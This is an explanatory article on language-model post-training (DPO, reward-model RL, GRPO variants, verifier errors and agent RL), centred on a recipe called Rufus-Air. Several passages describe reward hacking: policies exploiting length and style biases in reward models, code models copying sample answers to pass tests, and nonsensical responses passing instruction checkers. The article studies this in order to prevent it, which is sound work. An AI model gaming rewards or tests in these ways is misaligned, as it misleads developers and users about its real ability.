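Djuhera and colleagues also scored the pairs with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its ranking matched the recorded preference only 70 to 80% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, and others involve nearly identical answers. But mislabelled pairs are especially harmful in DPO, because when a model correctly ranks the better answer higher, DPO treats the ranking as an error and pushes the model harder towards the worse answer. The researchers built a cleaner mixture from all five datasets by filtering on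 request quality and reward. It was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's set, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning on a reward model

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which becomes less relevant as the policy changes. The alternative is to keep the reward model and have the policy generate new answers throughout training, so that the feedback always applies to the policy's current behaviour. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

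Reinforcement learning with a reward model takes more computing than direct preference optimisation (DPO). When the Tülu 3 team compared DPO with PPO, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine and PPO about 28 hours on two. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but the team hadn't tuned the reward model, so the comparison is better evidence of the difference in computing than of how well PPO could perform. Rafailov and colleagues also found DPO at least as effective as PPO, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

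The more serious problem is reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. Every reward model makes mistakes. Under DPO, labelling errors do limited damage because the set of answers is fixed. With reinforcement learning, the policy generates thousands of new answers at every step, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy will probably find it eventually.

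### Rufus-Air's final stage

This risk is why the Amazon team put RLHF last in the Rufus-Air recipe. A learned reward for open-ended answers is much easier to fool than a program that checks a sum, so the team wanted the policy to train on the learned reward as briefly as possible. The stage was meant to address answers that had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and to check final answers for harmful or incoherent content, which no earlier stage had done.

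The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy generated five answers to each of 768 requests. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers, but they don't report a DPO run for comparison.

Finding suitable requests proved difficult. The team considered three public datasets and reports three failures:

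- Training on all the requests in HH-RLHF, a collection of short conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction-following.
- HelpSteer3 has more varied and complex requests, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.
- Requests with detailed instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met complex constraints.

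The team eventually returned to HH-RLHF, removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, and trained on the remaining 75,815 requests. These are simple by current standards, and their recorded answers average under 80 tokens. The team's experience suggests that a reward model is safest to use on requests it can score reliably, even if they are less interesting. The report gives no scores for the failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how much damage they did.

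The stage raised the model's win rate on both parts of Arena-Hard v2, a test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Hard Prompt and from 38.6% to 53.0% on Creative Writing. The two gains are almost equal, at about 0.51 and 0.58, when converted into Bradley–Terry rewards, which adjust for win rates having less room to rise as they approach 100%. This conversion is only approximate for an average over many requests.

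This stage apparently did little damage, as the other scores the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. But the Creative Writing score remained well below the 60.3% of the official GLM-4.5-Air, which has the same base model. Chang and colleagues note that they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. Their benchmarks don't include a safety test, so they can't show whether the stage made the answers less harmful.

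### Length, style and judged quality

The best-documented weakness of learned rewards is a preference for long answers, which starts in the data. In all three datasets that the Amazon team examined, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones: 1,055 tokens against 624 in a collection of votes from the public Chatbot Arena, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in HH-RLHF. Pairs made without people have the same bias. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strong-against-weak pairs. Longer answers may well be more helpful, but a model trained on these pairs can easily learn to favour length itself.

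DPO can add to the problem, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio of a 100-token answer rises by about 1 and that of a 600-token answer by about 6. Length-normalised DPO removes this effect by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. In an early Tülu 3 test, plain DPO scored 55.2, slightly below the SFT model's 55.7, while the best length-normalised run reached 57.3. Dividing makes the log-ratios much smaller, so β has to be larger. An OLMo 2 experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses β = 5, which isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 of plain DPO.

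Another remedy is to filter the pairs. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 limited the difference in length within each pair to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. After DPO, the model scored lower on maths tests such as AIME, where long working helps. However, Ai2 almost always preferred its shorter answers in informal testing, according to the Olmo 3 report. The model also scored better after the later reinforcement learning stage, which Ai2 thinks is because shorter answers made better use of that stage's length limit.

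Rufus-Air puts the length penalty in the reward. It lowers the reward of an answer that is too long, but only if that reward is positive. The weakness of this rule is that rewards in the Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so whether an answer's reward is positive depends partly on accidents of how the reward model was trained. On some requests, all the answers could score below zero and escape the penalty, however long they were.

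Length is easy to measure and correct for, but style is harder. Human evaluators can prefer fluent, confident answers even when they are less factual, as happened in 2023 with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. A reward model trained on such ratings would score confident, polished answers higher, and a policy trained against it would produce more of them.

The same thing can happen when a judge scores the benchmark. Suppose a judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but every extra 100 tokens adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. Two equally useful models should each win half their comparisons. If one of them pads its answers by 200 tokens, their reward rises by 1 and it wins 73% of the time, even though its answers are no more useful. A developer who trains against a reward model with a similar bias toward length would see both reward and win rate rise, and could easily take this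 as confirmation that the model had improved.

Olmo 3's results show that a model's judged quality can rise while other abilities decline, and the reverse. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 69.1 to 78.6. Its coding score also rose, but its scores on two tests of precise instruction-following, IFEval and IFBench, fell by 3.3 and 2.6 points. Much longer reinforcement learning later raised the released model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 but cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 74.2 back to 69.1, so the extra training would look harmful on AlpacaEval alone.

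The Arena-Hard gains of Rufus-Air deserve some caution for the same reason. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is a different model from the one that supplied the reward, which makes the result more convincing than a higher reward alone. But two language models can favour the same style, and the Amazon team used only one judge. The team also tracked the reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training. It didn't train on them, but if the reward curve influenced which version it released, the final score is probably a little too high. The opponent, GPT-4 from March 2023, is also far weaker than current closed models, so we can't tell much from even an 89% win rate about how Rufus-Air would compare with them.

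## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier instead of a reward model, so the policy has fewer ways to get a high reward for a bad output. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a later variant.

### One training step

Suppose the policy is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It writes 16 separate responses. Four end with the correct answer, 47, and most of the others end with 53 because they count the multiples of 15 twice. The verifier compares each final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 to the four correct responses and 0 to the other twelve.

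Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the group's average. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes every token in the correct answers slightly more likely and every token in the wrong answers slightly less likely, even tokens in sound reasoning steps. A real training step covers many problems at once. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage used 256 per step, with 16 answers to each.

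PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second model to estimate how well the policy should be doing, and that model is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. Its objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}\right]$$

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

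$$w_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the problem, and G is the number of answers in the group.
- y_i is the i-th answer, n_i its length in tokens, y_{i,t} its t-th token and y_{i,<t} the tokens before that one.
- u_{i,t} is what that token adds to the objective before averaging.
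- r_i is the verifier's reward for the answer, and A_i is its advantage.
- p_θ is the policy in training, and p_old is the earlier copy of it that wrote the answers.
- w_{i,t} is the ratio of the token's probability now to its probability when p_old wrote it.
- ε limits how far that ratio can usefully move.
- D_{i,t} estimates how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.
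- The expectation 𝔼 averages over problems and over groups of answers from p_old.

The ratio matters because developers often make several updates from one batch of answers, so the policy has already changed by the second update. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token in a correct answer is 20% more likely than it was at sampling. The original DeepSeekMath run made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the limit never applied. It used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers sampled for each, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

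As Liu and colleagues point out, a rule-based verifier doesn't become less reliable when the policy drifts, so many later recipes set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero. This also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory.

### What DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO change

Plain GRPO often performs poorly on long reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied it to Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model scored 30 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model, which suggests that DeepSeek's report omitted important details. The DAPO team then added five changes, one at a time, and published its code and data.

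| Change, in the order added | Failure it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning loses reward for running out of room | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | The policy settles into near-identical answers | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | A sudden penalty at the limit adds noise | 41 |
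| Average over all tokens in the group | Long, rambling answers escape correction | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | Ever fewer problems in each batch teach anything | 50 |

The changes were cumulative, so the table doesn't show what each would contribute alone. The least obvious change raises the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding further increases. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Plain GRPO therefore easily reinforces tokens the model already favors but holds back unlikely tokens that led to correct answers. A higher upper limit gives those unlikely tokens more room to rise.

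Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, removes two divisions from the GRPO objective. The first divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a 1,000-token one. The policy can then reduce its penalty by making wrong answers longer. This bias may explain some of the growth in answer length that developers had often taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In the researchers' experiments, wrong answers were much shorter without this division. The second divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

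Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) deals with training runs that collapse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, trace the collapses to GRPO's token-by-token ratios, which are noisy because each rests on a single sampled token. The noise is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. In one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10% of the experts active for a given answer changed after each update, so token probabilities could jump for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

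$$s_i=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so jumps in single tokens largely cancel out. Clipping then keeps or drops an entire answer. In the Qwen team's tests, GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster with the same amount of compute. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. The benefit may therefore come from clipping whole answers, which would be a simpler explanation than the Qwen team's.

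The Amazon team trained Rufus-Air, a mixture-of-experts model, using GSPO for the reasoning and coding stages and GRPO for the instruction-following and later agent stages.

### When the standard deviation misleads

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when every reward is 0 or 1. It becomes a problem when a noisy judge gives partial credit, as Chang and colleagues show with a group of 16 answers.

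If one answer earns 1 and the other fifteen earn 0, the average is 0.0625 and the sample standard deviation (which divides by 15 instead of 16) is 0.25. The successful answer's advantage is 0.9375 / 0.25, or +3.75. If all 16 answers are wrong but the judge gives one of them 0.1 for being partly right, the average and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, and that answer's advantage is again +3.75.

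| Group of 16 | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| One answer earns 1.0, the rest 0 | +3.75 | +0.94 |
| One answer earns 0.1, the rest 0 | +3.75 | +0.09 |
| Eight answers earn 1.0, eight earn 0 | +0.97 | +0.50 |

With the division, a stray tenth of a point therefore has as much influence as a real solution to a hard problem, and nearly four times as much as a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, it has a tenth of the influence of the real solution.

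This mattered in Rufus-Air's search stage, where a language model graded answers from 0 to 1 and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. The training questions were also hard, so groups with a single success were common. The Amazon team ran the stage with and without the division and changed nothing else. The run without it led at every matched evaluation, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. With only one pair of runs, the size of the lead is uncertain, but its direction is the one expected from the arithmetic.

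### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier can err in two ways. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one.

Maths verifiers extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with the stored answer. They tend to produce false negatives because one quantity can be written in many ways. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that rule-based verifiers have trouble with differences in units, and *TinyV* (2025) found that words in the answer or the key were the main cause of wrongly rejected answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests for such errors without a human judge by rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. The DAPO team avoided most of the problem by using a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number.

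Using a language model as the verifier makes the comparison more flexible, but it brings back the risk that the policy learns to fool the verifier. Even a perfect comparison checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) counts this as a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning.

Code verifiers run the program against tests, and their main weakness is false positives from missing tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that an average of 8.27% of incorrect solutions passed all of a problem's original tests. Extra generated tests reduced this to 2.11%, but for 134 of 257 problems they also rejected some solutions known to be correct. Either error can harm training. In experiments for *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), adding problems with weak or faulty tests made training settle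 early on a poor policy or collapse entirely.

Rufus-Air's coding stage ran at most 50 tests per problem, the same ones for every attempt. This keeps the reward consistent, but a program that fails only on an omitted test would earn full reward every time.

A policy may also write code that targets the tests instead of solving the problem. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 of its trained model's attempts and found that 60 contained a hack, usually sample answers copied into the program. Of those 60, 59 failed the hidden tests, so the hacks added almost nothing to the benchmark score. They could have raised it much more if the model had been able to see all the tests.

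Puzzle verifiers usually check whether an answer obeys the rules, because a puzzle may have several solutions. Rufus-Air's puzzles came from 134 generators, each with its own checking function. A mistake in one function could affect every puzzle of that type, and the policy would have thousands of chances to find it. Chang and colleagues describe these rewards as low-noise but don't give an error rate. For science questions they used approximate text matching, which would rate "hypothermia" and "hyperthermia" as nearly identical even though they are opposite conditions.

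Instruction verifiers check constraints such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs and use the word 'therefore' once". They check these accurately but ignore everything else, so a nonsensical response can pass. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), models trained with such verifiers tend to satisfy constraints well while giving poor responses. IFBench's standard score also measures only compliance, so Rufus-Air's large lead on it is weak evidence that its answers were useful.

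How much do these errors matter? If a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. *Rate or Fate* (2026) concludes that verifier errors mostly slow training as long as J is positive, and that no amount of compute helps once J reaches zero. For the same J, false positives often do more damage than false negatives.

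That analysis assumes that errors fall at random among right or wrong answers, which real errors rarely do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance of the true answer, then one whose range was half as wide and entirely on one side of the true answer. The second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A low error rate before training is therefore only weak evidence that training will go well, since training will push the policy toward whatever errors the verifier still accepts.

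### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each answer's reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Generating these long answers then uses compute without improving the policy.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is mixed is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With 16 answers, a problem with a 50% success rate almost always gives a mixed group. The chance falls to 15% at a 1% success rate and to under 2% at a 0.1% success rate. Problems the policy solves 99% of the time are as wasteful as those it solves 1% of the time.

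Developers therefore filter problems by difficulty. For its reasoning stage, the Amazon team first removed problems that GPT-OSS-120B, one of the teacher models for its SFT data, never solved, since many of these probably had faulty answer keys. It then removed problems that its own policy never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. During training, it sampled up to four times as many problems as it needed and applied the same limits again. As the policy improved, it began occasionally solving problems that had been too hard, which made them eligible for training. The training set therefore became harder without a planned schedule.

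Some direct evidence supports this approach. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets at the same sampling budget and found that medium-difficulty problems gave the best average maths results in all three model settings.

But filtering also discards the problems that would extend the policy's range most. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's method for this, because hard problems nearly always drop out when every problem gets the same number of attempts. It proposes giving hard problems more attempts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, increasing the attempts from 16 to 64 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures from 15% to 47%. Rufus-Air's coding stage used 64 attempts per problem and kept problems that the policy had failed in all four trial runs.

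*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that resampling until a success appears can triple the computing. The paper instead mixes in a few worked solutions and reports good results with only 128. This helps when the policy can't find a first success on its own, but a person or another model has to write the solutions.

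Filtering with GPT-OSS-120B excludes any problem that this teacher couldn't solve in the attempts it was given. This matters for parity claims because Rufus-Air gets no practice on those problems in the reasoning stage, though it can still become more reliable than the teacher on the rest.

### Rufus-Air's reasoning, coding and instruction stages

The table gives the main results of the three stages, each measured against the model from the stage before.

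| Stage | Training data | Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 121,161 problems | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 | +5.3 |
| | | AIME 25 | 90.8 | 88.0 | −2.8 |
| Coding | 29,405 problems | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@1 | 68.6 | 75.9 | +7.3 |
| | | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@8 | 85.1 | 87.4 | +2.3 |
| Instruction-following | About 27,000 prompts | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | +14.0 |
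| | | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 | +24.7 |

The reasoning data contained 57,736 maths problems, 43,199 science questions and 20,226 puzzles. The policy was already solving about 90% of AIME problems, so it had little room to improve in maths. The 2.8-point drop is equivalent to less than one problem.

The GPQA gain is somewhat uncertain, because the team tuned the stage against GPQA and the score was back at 67.9 after the coding stage. Either the coding stage undid the gain or the two measurements aren't comparable. The second explanation has some support, because the model from the instruction-following stage scores 71.1 on GPQA in one results table and 73.4 in another. The finished model's score of 75.6 does suggest that the pipeline as a whole improved on SFT.

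In the coding stage, the limit of 64,000 tokens per answer was a bottleneck. Between 11% and 28% of attempts at each step hit the limit before finishing, and the team excluded those from training. It doubled the limit at step 23, after which almost no attempts hit it and the score continued to rise. The team kept the model from step 33 because it had the highest LiveCodeBench score. Using the same test to choose the model and report its results makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

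About 14,000 of the instruction-following examples were single requests, each with two to six constraints that a program could check. The other 13,000 were conversations in which a language model played a difficult user who added instructions, changed earlier ones and introduced distractions. Programs checked the requirements they could, and an LLM judge graded the rest. An answer earned a reward only if it met every requirement.

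The policy improved most on Multi-challenge, which tests instruction following over several turns and on which it had started with a low score. Its final answers also became shorter. In another run, the team added optional requirements, making about ten requirements per example, and the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers in an attempt to cover them all. RLVR can therefore show the same length bias as reward models if the checklist rewards saying more.

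### New abilities or greater reliability

On LiveCodeBench, pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Coding RL raised pass@1 by 7.3 points and pass@8 by only 2.3, which suggests that the policy mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The gains differ partly because pass@8 had less room to rise. They are closer as shares of the failures before coding RL, which fell by about 23% for single attempts and 15% for eight attempts.

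*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison the centre of a dispute. It compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on maths, and also tested trained models on code and on questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The DAPO model started far ahead of its base model, but that lead also disappeared with more attempts.

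Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of them, 24 with at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can add new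 ways of reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different reading in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, further training made the model's answers less varied and barely improved its accuracy. On two harder benchmarks, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

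They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when some become newly solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, so this experiment presumably depended on penalising wrong answers outright instead of comparing them with the group's average.

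They argue that a problem solved once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it can't extend the range of problems the model can solve. This is a little too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes be solved in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is about 92%, so training could raise that figure by at most about 8 percentage points and could lower it by much more. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on these rarely solved problems and recommends that developers report how many of them a model can no longer solve after training.

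Another 2026 argument, from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, makes the two sides look less opposed. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically impossible before, without having learned any new kind of step.

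Studies of models' internals have also produced mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible because a model could form some new features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

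The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' account of what standard training mostly does, but not the stronger claim that it can never do more. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, usually trained on maths, so it is a weak guide to the largest training runs. Single-attempt gains can also mislead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that even random rewards have raised some models' maths scores.

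### Catching up from a weaker base

If RLVR mainly improves reliability, the base model sets an approximate ceiling on performance. Suppose an open base model can solve 60% of a set of hard problems within 256 attempts, and a closed model solves 75% on the first attempt. Better reinforcement learning alone probably wouldn't close that gap. The developer would need a stronger base model or a stronger teacher, and using a stronger teacher would bring back the dependence on other companies' models.

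If RLVR can add abilities, a developer with a weaker base model could catch up by spending more on training, with harder problems and more attempts at each. If the step-by-step argument is right, this would work best on long tasks made up of familiar steps, which describes much of the work developers want agents to do. It would work less well where the model lacks a necessary fact or technique altogether.

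Reinforcement learning is less effective on a weak base model, because the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reinforce. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with little mathematical training. Reinforcement learning alone barely improved it, but the same method produced much larger gains after further pretraining on mathematical text. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often can't succeed unless the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers.

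Before committing to an expensive RL run, developers can do a cheap test by sampling a few hundred answers per problem from their starting model and counting the problems it solves at least once. A low count suggests spending the money on pretraining or SFT first.

RLVR also affects how to test for parity. An open model that RLVR has made very reliable could match a closed model on pass@1 but fall behind when both get 100 attempts and a program picks out the correct one. Some users generate and filter many attempts in this way, especially for code and mathematical proofs. Outsiders can check for such a gap by paying for 100 attempts from the closed model.

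## Reinforcement learning for agents that use tools

An agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading each result before deciding what to do next. The tools act on an environment, which may be a database, a folder of code or the open web. Developers train agents with the same reinforcement learning algorithms they use to train models on maths problems, often with the same pass-or-fail reward, but a single attempt can take a hundred tool calls or more.

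An agent's actions change the state of its environment, so if it deletes a file in its third tool call, the file is still missing in its thirtieth. The reward comes only at the end, and GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a pointless early search if the final answer is right. Attempts also require far more computing resources. In the Rufus-Air recipe, the reasoning stage generated 4,096 attempts per step on 8 machines. The coding-agent stage generated 1,024 per step on 16 machines, and each attempt also needed its own virtual computer and a run of a test suite.

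### One task from start to reward

The first of Rufus-Air's agent stages uses AgentWorldModel, a collection of about 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments. Each environment has a database and a server with about 35 tools that read or change the database. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic announced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. One environment imitates a music streaming service, and one of its tasks is to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. Chang and colleagues describe this task and the tool that creates the playlist, but the other details below are illustrative.

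1. The training software loads a fresh copy of the database and gives the policy the request, along with descriptions of all the tools.
2. The policy searches for the artist. The server returns two artists with similar names.
3. The policy picks the right one and asks for that artist's tracks in order of popularity.
4. It calls the tool that creates a playlist. The database now contains an empty playlist owned by the current user.
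5. It adds the tracks. One call fails because of a wrong track number, so the policy reads the error and tries again.
6. It tells the user that the playlist is ready, which ends the attempt.
7. A program written for this task inspects the database and gives a reward of 1 if the playlist is correct and 0 otherwise.

The program ignores the agent's final message, so an agent that claims success without adding any tracks receives no reward. It also accepts any sequence of tool calls that leads to the right final state, which suits tasks that can be completed correctly in many ways.

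AgentWorldModel originally had two further rewards, one from an LLM judge to compensate for faults in the environments and one for correctly using a two-step procedure to discover and call tools. The Amazon team listed every tool in the prompt, which made the discovery step unnecessary, and replaced the judge with a filter that removed tasks neither the policy nor a larger Qwen3 model ever completed. This filter removes tasks whose verifier rejects everything, but it can't detect a verifier that accepts too much, such as a program that checks whether a playlist exists but not what is on it.

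### Rufus-Air's three agent stages

The table shows each stage's size and its results, measured against the model from the stage before. All scores are for single attempts.

| Stage | Training tasks | Attempts per step | Source of reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | about 2,000 | 3,072 | Check of the final database | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| | | | | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
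| Coding agent | about 4,000 | 1,024 | Software tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| | | | | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| Search agent | about 2,200 | 512 | LLM judge | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| | | | | Seal-0 | 48.6 | 54.0 |

The general stage has the clearest result, a gain of 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas. Its training environments were all synthetic, while MCP-Atlas uses 36 real servers with 220 tools, so the gain suggests that the policy learned behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar tools. Before this stage, the model scored about the same as the official GLM-4.5-Air (35.9). The stage ran for 68 steps, or about 209,000 attempts, and scores in maths, science and coding held steady or rose slightly.

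In the coding stage, the agent has one tool, which runs shell commands. Each task consists of a written instruction, a recipe for building the software environment and a set of tests. The tests are added to the sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works, only after the agent finishes, so it can't read the expected answers and copy them into its program.

The 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, equivalent to 11 of the test's 500 software faults, did not last. The finished Rufus-Air scores 65.6, the same as before the coding-agent stage. The team didn't run this test after the search stage, so it can't tell whether search training or RLHF undid the gain, and some of the gain may have been noise. The Terminal-Bench score rose instead, to 42.7 in the finished model. The team stopped the coding-agent stage when its compute ran out, with about 10,000 tasks unused, so these figures don't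 show well what longer training could achieve.

The finished Rufus-Air model leads the official GLM-4.5-Air by 15 points on SWE-bench Verified (65.6 to 50.6), but the entire lead existed before the coding-agent stage began. Supervised fine-tuning is the most likely source, since recorded coding-agent sessions made up almost a fifth of its trained tokens. Similarly, the search stage accounts for only 3 points of a 14-point lead on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

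The search agent can search the web, extract the text of a page and run short Python programs. The team started with 36,614 candidate training questions from a public collection and removed about a quarter because the policy could answer them without tools. It then gave the policy eight attempts at each remaining question, with tools, and kept about 2,200 that the policy answered correctly one to three times.

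By these figures, the second filter took roughly 220,000 search attempts, about ten times as many as training did. Training ran for 40 steps of 32 questions each, so it used at most 1,280 of the 2,200 questions. Chang and colleagues estimate that one pass over BrowseComp's 1,266 questions takes around 100,000 tool calls and costs a few hundred dollars at list prices. They trained with a cheaper internal search service. A team without one could spend tens of thousands of dollars on filtering alone if each attempt used as many calls as an attempt on BrowseComp.

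During training, the agent's attempts first became shorter, and then a group of long, productive ones appeared. In the samples the team examined, the number of attempts with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 to 133, and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%. The benchmarks used a search service that the agent had never trained on, so the gains probably don't come from quirks of the training service.

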